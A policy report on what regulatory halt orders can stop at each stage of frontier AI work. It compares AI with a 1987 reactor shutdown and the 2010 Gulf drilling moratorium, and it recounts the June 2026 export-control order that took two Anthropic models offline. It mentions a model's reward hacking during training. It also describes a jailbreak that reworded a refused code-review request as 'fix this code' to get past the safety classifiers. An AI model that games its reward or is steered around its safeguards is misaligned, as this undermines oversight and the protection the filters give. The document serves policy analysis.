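# What a regulatory halt order could practically stop in frontier AI

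## Halt orders and the stages of frontier AI work

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority or a court to stop an activity. Regulators give such orders to airlines, chemical plants and railways, mostly under statutes written for those industries. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. Authorities that have tried to halt parts of these companies' work have mostly had to use laws written for other purposes. How much an order can stop depends on its legal form and on the stage the model has reached when the order arrives. A model in training sits in data centres that one company owns or rents, but once published it may be on thousands of other people's computers.

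### Four legal forms

A preclearance rule lets an authority halt an activity before it starts. Nobody may begin the activity until the authority approves it, as with a new medicine, so the authority can halt it by refusing approval or delaying the decision, without having to shut anything down. The applicant usually has to show that the activity is safe and bears the cost of any delay.

An authority that grants a permit can also suspend or revoke it, but this power is useless against a firm that never needed a permit. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of powers to interrupt machines, cites the case as a sign that agencies already halt software-driven systems.

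Some agencies can order an ongoing activity to stop without a judge's approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration did this in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. The order took effect immediately. Courts review such orders only afterwards, so the company has to comply in the meantime.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A claimant must ask for it and persuade a judge to grant it. US federal courts weigh four factors before granting a preliminary injunction, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that showing only a possibility of irreparable harm is not enough. Some statutes let a regulator either seek an injunction or issue its own order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can sue to restrain a polluter immediately, and if a lawsuit is not practicable, it can issue its own order for up to sixty days.

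In practice these forms overlap, because an authority can create a permission requirement overnight and then withhold the permission. Under export controls, the Commerce Department can create such a requirement with an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without the usual public consultation (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Formally, the company lacks a licence for its next transaction, but for a service that is already running, the letter has the effect of an order to stop.

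### One model, from training run to download

A trained model is a set of files holding billions of numbers called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so the first question about any halt is where the weights are.

Developers produce a model's weights in a training run, a computation that adjusts them step by step over weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The chips and the data centres that house them are called compute. Some developers own their compute, and many rent it from a cloud provider, a company that sells the use of its data centres. Because machines fail often at this scale, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model from which the run can resume. The weights and checkpoints are stored in or near the data centre.

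Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, make a training run easy to stop. An engineer at the developer can end the run with a command, the cloud provider can cut off the machines, or the electricity supplier can cut the power. The developer loses the work done since the last checkpoint and the use of some very expensive chips while they are idle. It can resume the run just as easily from that checkpoint, unless someone has deleted it.

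An outsider probably wouldn't notice if a developer stopped a training run. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. In April it froze the simulated tasks on which its models were then learning by trial and reward. According to Perez, Anthropic disclosed neither interruption until the end of August. The public learned of them only because the company chose to publish. A regulator that ordered a run to stop would need its own access to the machines or their records to know whether the developer had obeyed.

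After the main run, the developer adjusts the existing weights in further training so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses dangerous requests. The weights are still on machines the developer controls, the same people can stop the work, and outsiders still cannot see it. A single round can be far smaller than the main run, which makes it harder to detect and easier to move to other machines. Further training can continue long after release. Developers also use it to repair faults in a model, so an order that stops all training stops those repairs too.

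Internal use often begins before the public has heard of the model. Staff run it to write code, do research and test other systems. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference, and each request takes only a fraction of the compute of a training run. The developer can stop internal use by withdrawing access from its employees or from the automated programs that call the model. Whoever operates the servers could shut them down, but that would also stop everything else running on them. Here too, outsiders depend on an announcement to know that use has stopped. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused some internal work with Astra, a model then in development.

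Once a model is released, its users can tell within minutes if the developer cuts them off. Most frontier models are released as hosted models, which people use through an app or website and other companies' software uses through an API, an interface for sending requests and receiving answers. Rozenshtein points out that the weights of a hosted model never leave the servers. The developer can cut off one customer, one country or everybody. Maldonado (2026) argues in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that a switch-off power applies fully only to hosted models, because they are the only ones the vendor can still patch, restrict or revoke access to.

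Halting a model may not fully stop the systems that use it. Many customers now run agents, programs that call a model repeatedly and act on its answers by sending messages, editing files or placing orders. The program and the model usually run on servers belonging to different firms. Perez distinguishes six places where someone could interrupt such a system: the model, its connections to tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the chips and the power supply. Stopping the model prevents new instructions, but the program keeps running and may still carry out the ones it has. Shutting down the program's server leaves the model available to everyone else, and the program can start again on another machine. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several of these places at once.

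Developers also sell access through cloud platforms. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer other companies' models to their business customers, usually by running a copy of the weights on their own servers. The developer and the cloud provider may then both be able to switch the model off, but whether either can do so alone depends on their contract and how they have set up the service. An order that names only the developer may not take full effect without the cloud provider's help. Customers would notice a halt at once, though a customer with access through two channels might lose one while the other still worked.

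Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own or rented machines, and train it further. A hosting site can remove the file, and people would see that it was gone, but the downloaded copies would remain. No single person or company can stop those copies from being used, and an outsider cannot tell how many are running. Maldonado concludes that the most meaningful point to intervene is before publication. That is hard to dispute, and it means an authority has to act before anyone outside the company has had much chance to examine the model.

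### No licence to revoke

US frontier developers need planning and environmental permits for buildings and generators, like any other business, but they hold no licence or other approval to train, use or release models, so regulators have none to withdraw.

AI law contains few other powers to halt a system. Of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed, from the United States, Europe, Asia, international bodies and companies, seven contain any binding requirement to stop something. The only American one is a California labelling law, which requires a provider to revoke a business customer's licence if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else. California and New York also require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither state's law gives an authority the power to interrupt the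 model during or after one. In the European Union, however, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model from the market.

It is harder to say how often missing legal authority is the real obstacle. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80% of them. In 632 incidents a stop was possible but absent, and in 506 of those the missing element was legal authority. That count depends on Perez's decision to treat deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Where the harm was physical or the system acted autonomously, the missing element was usually technical. The incidents are also mostly public harms from products in use, so they are poor evidence about training runs or internal use, where a failure may never reach a database.

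The main federal text on frontier models is Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs officials to create a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

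The NSA can assess a model without the developer's consent, even if the developer declines to hand it over. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers may not be told the result, and quoted Christopher Koopman, the head of a think tank, objecting that the label "isn't voluntary at all". But the label by itself stops nothing. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) found no penalty in the order for a developer that stays out and no authority to delay or block a release.

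The order also has a disclaimer in section 3(c): "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. Lawyers have tended to read this too broadly. Hayes and colleagues describe it as a bar on mandatory licensing, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, apply it to the whole order. The disclaimer means only that section 3 doesn't grant the power to impose such a requirement. Section 5 preserves the authority agencies have under other laws, so the order doesn't stop an agency from using a licensing power it finds in another statute. The Commerce Department did this ten days after the signing, when it issued an export-control order against two Anthropic models.

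Most of what the voluntary framework requires of those who join is unknown. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported on 4 August that only a select group of companies would see the details. The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed which models it covers among the open questions. Conner's headline calls it a "de facto" licensing system, and the label has some merit, since a nonbinding government request has delayed a release. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026, under protest, because the government asked it to. The request rested only on voluntary agreements, so it was not a halt order.

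The scheme has gaps even if it works as designed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss models if major developers decline to take part or if officials draw the criteria too narrowly. The 30 days also count back from a planned release to outside partners, so there is no date to count from when a developer keeps a model for its own use.

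Authorities that want to halt AI work have to use laws written for other purposes, each with its own limits. Export control governs what crosses a border or reaches a foreign national, so it can restrict a company's foreign employees but leaves its American staff free to continue. Data protection law governs the use of personal information, and consumer protection law governs how firms treat their customers. All of these are much easier to apply to a product with users than to a training run.

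### Five questions for any halt

Halts that seem similar as written can have very different effects. They can be compared by asking what stopped, how fast, who had to act, what continued, and what ended the halt. The Boeing 737 MAX grounding shows how to apply these questions.

The order stopped every flight of the aircraft by US operators or in US airspace. An order's label is a poor guide to what it stops. When the US road safety regulator "recalled" about two million Teslas in 2023 over a driver-assistance feature, the cars received a software update and stayed on the road.

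How quickly a halt order takes effect depends on how long the authority takes to decide and how long others take to comply. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, within days of the second crash but two days after China. The airlines, which were easy to find and already under the agency's supervision, then complied almost immediately. An order to halt an AI model might have to reach the developer, a cloud provider and customers running their own agents, and the party that a court can bind may not be the one that has the model's weights.

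Aircraft already in the air when a grounding order took effect could continue to their soonest planned landing. Activity that continues after an AI halt order may be harder to contain. A second copy of the model might keep running, as might a training run that the order did not mention, and messages and payments that an agent sent before anyone stopped it might still take effect.

The grounding lasted 20 months. It had no set end date, and lifting it did not depend on investigators finishing their work on the crashes. Flights could resume once each aircraft had the corrections the regulator had specified, including new software. Perez found that none of the forty AI governance instruments fully specifies when a halted system may start again.

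## Stopping a reactor and an offshore drilling platform

The US government has halted reactors and drilling rigs as well as aircraft. In 1987 it shut a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania for two years, and in 2010 it suspended deepwater oil drilling in the Gulf of Mexico for four and a half months. Neither activity could stop as soon as the order arrived, because a reactor stays hot and an unfinished well stays under pressure. Both halts still worked, although a court blocked the drilling order within a month and officials had to write another.

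### The Peach Bottom order

In 1987 the Philadelphia Electric Company ran two reactors, Units 2 and 3, at Peach Bottom in York County, Pennsylvania. Each could supply about 1,100 megawatts of electricity. On 24 March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, received a tip that control-room operators were sleeping on duty. It ordered the station shut a week later. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), a circular to other reactor operators, staff had slept or been inattentive at times for at least five months, mostly at night, and managers knew or should have known. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had also played video games and left the control room unattended.

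The NRC could order the shutdown without a judge's approval. The Atomic Energy Act lets the agency shut a plant when it lacks reasonable assurance that the plant operates safely, as GAO (1987), the audit office of Congress, explained. The agency could therefore act because it no longer trusted the people at the controls, without finding a broken valve or showing that an accident was close. The company's operating licences also required it to obey current and future NRC orders, as NRC's *Exemption* for the station notes. The NRC's order was titled "Order Suspending Power Operation and Order to Show Cause" and took effect on issuance, according to Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission's *Order*. A show-cause order leaves it to the recipient to argue that the action is wrong.

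The company's own operators carried out the shutdown. Unit 2 was already out of service for refuelling. The order gave them 36 hours to shut Unit 3, and *Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station Status Report* (Linville, 1987) dates the unit's cold shutdown from 1 April, the day after the order. In cold shutdown, the nuclear chain reaction has ended and the cooling water is below its normal boiling point.

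The NRC could check for itself that the company had obeyed. *Peach Bottom Shift Inspection Watch List* (Cowgill, 1987) assigned inspectors to cover the control room around the clock from 27 March, four days before the order. The agency also kept resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time. In September, Linville reported to NRC managers that both units were cold, with the water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit (66 °C). The company added its own monitoring. In a memo of 7 April, the plant's operations superintendent told staff that five engineers would monitor the control room on every shift for six to eight weeks.

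*Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (Gutierrez, 1987) records a phone call in which a company lawyer passed on a claim that an operator had twice had to wake an NRC inspector. The lawyer had received the claim through several people, and Gutierrez did not judge whether it was true.

Although the NRC had inspectors at the plant, it took years to decide to stop Unit 3, which then shut down in about a day. *Enforcement History* (Gallo, 1987) lists 29 earlier warnings, meetings, fines and other enforcement steps at Peach Bottom since April 1981, including six fines totaling $485,000. In June 1985 an inspector saw an operator at the Unit 3 controls with his eyes closed and his head tilted back. Thomas Murley, who headed the NRC's reactor office, later told Maryland's members of Congress that the operator denied being asleep and said he had been trying to fool the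 inspector. The GAO found that the agency had no guidelines on how bad a plant's problems had to become before it would order a shutdown, and that the commissioners could not agree on the specifics.

### Heat after shutdown

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Operators can end that reaction in seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain it. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing energy as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat, which fades at a rate set by the physics of the fragments.

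Take a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, slightly less than a Peach Bottom unit. If it has been running for a long time, decay heat just after shutdown is about 6.5% of full power:

0.065 × 3,000 MW = 195 MW

A day later it is about 0.5%:

0.005 × 3,000 MW = 15 MW

Boiling away a kilogram of water already at boiling point takes about 2.26 megajoules at normal pressure, so 15 megawatts of heat can boil away about 24 tonnes an hour. If nobody removes the heat or replaces the water, the fuel eventually overheats and can melt. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but the fuel in three of them melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for their cooling systems.

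A shut-down reactor still needs pumps, electricity and alert staff. Linville's report covers two weeks in which Unit 2 twice lost its shutdown cooling. On 28 August, removing a fuse for maintenance closed two valves and stopped a pump. A week later, an engineer moved a loose wire to read a label, with the same result. Operators restored cooling within minutes both times, and after more than five months out of service the reactor was producing far less heat than on the first day of the shutdown. Still, safety depended on the same staff whose inattention had caused the shutdown. The NRC had provided for this by ordering the company to explain how it would meet every safety requirement while the reactors were cold.

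### Earning permission to restart

The order had no end date. According to NRC's *Modification of Requirements of Order* (1989), the company had to keep both units cold until the agency said otherwise, and it had to produce a comprehensive plan for safe operation before it could propose a restart.

The company submitted a plan in August 1987. NRC staff stopped reviewing it in October because, according to NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the plan did not address the company's inability to find its own problems or show how the proposed remedies matched the causes. The company reorganised its nuclear business, its chairman and its president retired in March 1988, and it submitted a revised plan in April. NRC accepted that plan in October and sent in an inspection team in February 1989.

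The commissioners voted 3–0 on 17 April 1989 to allow a restart (Chilk, 1989, *Staff Requirements*). Nine days later the NRC's regional administrator let Unit 2 run at up to 35% of full power so that the company could show that its changes worked in practice. Murley had told Congress that there would be several such "hold points", each needing the agency's approval to pass. The Los Angeles Times reported that reaching full power would take several months and put the cost to the company at about $250 million, including replacement electricity, plant modifications and its share of a $1.25 million fine (*NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*).

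The NRC could reject an inadequate answer and wait, because the reactors stayed off in the meantime. That gave it great power over the company's management, and the company had little guidance in advance on how much change would be enough. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found the agency's restart actions reasonable but recommended written criteria, including independent review and public participation. The NRC adopted guidelines in March 1990, almost a year after it let Peach Bottom restart.

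### The Gulf drilling moratorium

In a blowout on 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped uncontrolled up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The resulting explosion killed eleven workers and sank the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the well leaked for 87 days. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, whose department leases the federal seabed to oil companies, suspended the drilling of new wells in water deeper than 500 feet (about 150 metres). The law firm Jackson Walker (2016) gives the suspension's length as six months.

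The order, known as a drilling moratorium, halted work on 33 wells and blocked permits for new ones. It left most of the Gulf's oil industry running. Wells already producing oil kept producing, and BP, which owned most of the leaking well, went on drilling the relief wells meant to seal it.

A crew cannot just switch off the drill and sail away. While drilling, it fills the hole with mud, a dense fluid whose weight holds back the oil and gas in the rock. The mud also fills the riser, the pipe between the seabed and a floating rig. When the rig disconnects the riser, seawater takes the place of that part of the mud. In 1,500 metres of water, with mud of 1,700 kilograms per cubic metre and seawater of 1,030, the pressure on the well falls by:

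(1,700 − 1,030) × 9.8 × 1,500 ≈ 10 million pascals

That is about 100 times atmospheric pressure. Before leaving, the crew must set cement or metal plugs in the well and test that they hold. The Macondo crew was doing this kind of work when its well blew out. It had begun replacing mud with seawater so that it could leave the well for later production, and the cement at the bottom failed. Interior therefore told operators to stop at the first safe point and secure their wells, instead of setting a single time for everyone to stop.

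The challenge came mostly from companies that serviced the drillers. They sued on 7 June, led by Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels. Another group of plaintiffs, the Chouest companies, built and ran vessels for deepwater work and employed more than 10,000 people, according to *Order and Reasons* (Feldman, 2010). Martin Feldman, the federal judge in the case, ruled for the plaintiffs on 22 June.

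The Interior Department had the power to suspend drilling. Schiff (2010), in *Administrative law and the Deepwater Horizon disaster*, a commentary for a group that litigates against regulation, gives the test as an unacceptable risk of serious or irreparable harm. ELR's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010), a case summary, reports that the judge thought the department had probably used this power arbitrarily. He saw no sign that Interior Secretary Salazar had considered alternatives or weighed safety against the policy of developing the leases. He also objected that officials had treated every deepwater rig as dangerous because one had failed, before anyone fully knew why.

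The Center for Progressive Reform's *Judge's Injunction Blocking Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling Discounts Statutory Intent* (2010) criticised the ruling for ignoring the emergency and Congress's intention that drilling should stop when necessary to protect the environment. That criticism is reasonable, since oil was still pouring into the Gulf. But the ruling also showed how the moratorium differed from the Peach Bottom shutdown. The NRC had evidence about the people it was stopping at Peach Bottom, while Interior stopped 33 wells on evidence about one rig. A regulator that halted every frontier developer after one company's accident would face the same objection, that it had evidence about only one of them.

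The injunction barred the government from enforcing the moratorium until a full trial, and Feldman (2010) gave officials 21 days to report how they had complied. Salazar immediately announced that he would issue a new order. Within two days the companies asked the court to enforce its injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order* (2010) denied that request as premature. The judge also refused to delay the injunction while the government appealed. In July an appeals court refused too, partly because the government had not shown that anyone was likely to resume drilling in the meantime. The halt largely continued even though the government had lost its order, because few companies would restart an expensive well when another order might stop it within weeks.

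On 12 July Salazar withdrew the first moratorium and issued a second, with a longer explanation and more evidence. The new order applied to rigs with certain equipment instead of rigs in a certain depth of water, but these were mostly the same rigs. Feldman later held the department in contempt for imposing it, as ELR reports, but the appeals court reversed that finding in 2012, holding that the injunction against enforcing the May order did not clearly forbid a new one. Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October 2010, seven weeks early. Operators then had to meet new safety rules, and Interior approved the first new deepwater well of the suspended kind only at the end of February 2011. Until then, the permit requirement kept operators from drilling such wells even without a moratorium.

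A handful of rigs left instead of waiting, far fewer than the industry had warned. Diamond Offshore, a drilling contractor, sent the Ocean Endeavor to Egypt and the Ocean Confidence to the Republic of the Congo. Rigs that left could drill abroad under contracts that might keep them there for months or years.

Estimates of the moratorium's economic cost varied widely. An internal Interior Department estimate in July put possible job losses at about 23,000. In September a group of federal agencies estimated a temporary loss of 8,000 to 12,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast, partly because rig companies had kept many of their workers. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University and a critic of the moratorium, had forecast about 8,000 lost jobs and $2.1 billion in lost output in the region over six months. All these figures depend on assumptions about how many rigs would leave and how long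 idle crews would stay on the payroll. The moratorium's effects are also hard to separate from those of the spill, which closed fisheries and kept tourists away.

### Why these activities could be stopped

Philadelphia Electric could not move its Peach Bottom reactors to another country, and an oil company cannot move a well. It can move a floating rig, though, and some rigs left the area covered by the drilling halt. Large AI data centres are also hard to move, but a developer can run its computation in any data centre with suitable chips and enough capacity.

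Both regulators also knew whom to order. Philadelphia Electric held the operating licences, and each offshore well had an operator with a lease and a drilling permit. These companies had accepted their regulator's authority before anything went wrong, and they needed its approval to resume. A frontier AI developer is just as easy to identify, but without a licence it has accepted no such authority.

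NRC inspectors were based at Peach Bottom before the order and knew the plant. An AI regulator without staff at the developer would have to arrange access in the middle of a crisis. But on-site inspectors don't catch everything, and the sleeping at Peach Bottom went on for months while they were there. They were much better at confirming that a known reactor was off than at finding out how the night shift behaved.

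The effects of stopping were also easy to see. A reactor that stops sends no electricity to the grid, and a drilling rig in the open sea is visible from the air. A data centre's power use would fall if all its chips stopped, but an order might forbid only training. The developer could then use the same chips for inference, and the electricity meter might show little difference.

The regulators' last advantage was that nobody could quickly copy the equipment. A new reactor takes years to build, and moving a rig from the Gulf to Egypt doesn't create a second rig. An AI model can be copied, so if a regulator sealed one data centre, the same model could still run in another.

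In other ways, AI is much easier to stop. Perez distinguishes a simple stop, such as the button beside an escalator, from a sequenced shutdown, in which operators must follow the right order to bring a plant to a safe state. Reactors and wells need a sequenced shutdown, but halting a training run is closer to a simple stop. Its chips can stop computing within seconds and cool soon afterwards, leaving no decay heat or pressurised well. The NRC allowed 36 hours for Unit 3 so that the operators had time to cool it safely. A training run needs no such delay for physical safety, and a delay that long would give a developer time to copy its files elsewhere.

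A model in use is harder to stop cleanly because other people rely on it. When Peach Bottom shut, the company bought replacement electricity, which reached customers over the same wires and ran the same appliances. If a business has built its customer service or software around one AI model, a substitute may behave differently, or the business's system may fail altogether. If the model helps to run a hospital or a power grid, a sudden halt could cause physical harm even though the chips are harmless. An order could stop training immediately but give these users a short time to switch.

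## How the United States took two hosted models offline in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everybody that evening, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The order was the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two weeks after the order, OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

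### The release and Amazon's warning

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, runs behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

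Customers could use Fable 5 through Anthropic's own apps and API or through several resellers. From the first day, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offered it both through Amazon's own Bedrock service and through a platform that Anthropic operates and Amazon bills for (AWS, 2026). Google Cloud and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, added it the same day.

The government knew the release was coming. Anthropic had spent weeks testing the safeguards with US officials, the British government's AI Security Institute and private testers. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), another source said only that Anthropic had told officials the date several times and nobody had objected.

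The trouble began with Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic shared their report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. According to her account, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code", which it did, and they turned the results, partly by hand, into scripts for testing the repairs.

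Repairs can help an attacker, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. But when the company ran the same tests on other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If those tests are right, the report revealed a gap in Fable 5's filters but no ability that the public lacked. Officials could still reasonably worry that a filter that missed a harmless request would also miss a dangerous one. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

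Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. According to Axios, Amazon called officials on the night of Thursday 11 June to share it, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. A source in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first official to hear of it. The Financial Times, quoted by thezvi, reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised only general concerns about frontier models. An anonymous source told thezvi that the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5.

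Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. He told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation, as S&P Global (2026) reported. A phone call could still have prompted the evaluation.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Officials spent hours on the morning of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Washington time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The deadline passed with the models still running, and Anthropic had not yet received an order.

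The two sides describe that refusal differently. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Rozenshtein reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as a route to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow technique. thezvi thought the government's case was nonsense, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down while it argued.

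Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote in the text that News Times (2026) reprinted. The requirement covered any export or transfer of either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever located. Violations would bring financial and civil penalties, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of the letter.

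Lutnick's order was about foreigners, but he wanted the models offline for everyone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called him that evening. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei said the company could not offer the model under these terms, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." A US official gave Axios much the same account.

Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived and about a day after Amazon's first call. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a week to go from a tip to an order at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

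### The legal basis

US export controls apply to physical goods and also to "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company can therefore export technology by emailing a blueprint.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a French colleague on a work visa, the law treats that as an export to France. U.S. citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so showing the design to a colleague with a green card would not count as an export.

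Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were not on the published list that covers most controlled items, and the Trump administration had abandoned a Biden-era rule that would have added some models' weights to it. Lutnick instead imposed the licence requirement with an "is informed" letter. Kessler told the House committee that such a letter needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

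Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

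The first ground is a poor fit for an order this broad. A model that finds software flaws would plainly interest Chinese or Russian intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepts that the risk had a factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick used it to require the same licence for every foreign person, whatever their nationality. The firm knew of no precedent for applying it so widely.

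The second ground has a procedural problem. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for such controls. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

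The hardest legal question is whether using a hosted model involves an export. When a user in Toronto sends a request, servers run the model and return text, but the user never receives the weights or the source code. As Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, access to a capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the United States.

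In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies across the cloud industry relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

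The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. If enough answers can reproduce much of the model's ability, then giving access is arguably a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) responds by comparing this to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, the form that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule still excludes object code, so the mere possibility of reconstruction doesn't seem to be enough.

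The other reply comes from Rozenshtein, who suggested that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for building a cyber weapon could qualify, and the user does receive those. But Lutnick's letter named the two models without mentioning particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and the letter's wording made the government's case look weaker.

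The argument for the order was strongest for foreign employees of Anthropic who could handle the weights directly, because they had access to the technology itself. It was weakest for the general public, and Anthropic said it had hundreds of millions of users.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. thezvi guessed that the company would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but that suing would look like a declaration of war on an administration it needed to negotiate with. But one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, a US company with staff in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls a week later.

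### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic's explanation was that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. A website can estimate a visitor's location, and according to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping foreign adversaries out. But location doesn't establish citizenship, so it can't be used to distinguish a French student in Boston from an American student in the next room.

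Checking users' citizenship was even harder when they reached Fable 5 through another company's product, because Anthropic sees requests from that company's account and may know nothing about the person who typed them. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that the order could also cover internal tools and automated agents that passed requests to the model, if foreign employees or contractors used them. To separate permitted users from forbidden ones, Anthropic would have needed citizenship records from its business customers, who would have had to collect them from their own customers. Anthropic had one evening to do this and faced penalties for mistakes.

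The practical explanation is sound, though it may be incomplete. Reddie notes that a complete shutdown might also have helped Anthropic politically, since angry American customers put pressure on the government. Lutnick's remark to Amodei makes it hard to fault the company for this, because Lutnick wanted the same result.

During the halt, Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. If it builds a working nationality check, it could comply with an identical order and still serve verified Americans. A regulator who wanted the whole model offline would then need a different power.

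### What continued

The order named two models, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the strongest alternative it offered to the public. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a new Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, on 30 June, so work on its launch must have continued during the halt.

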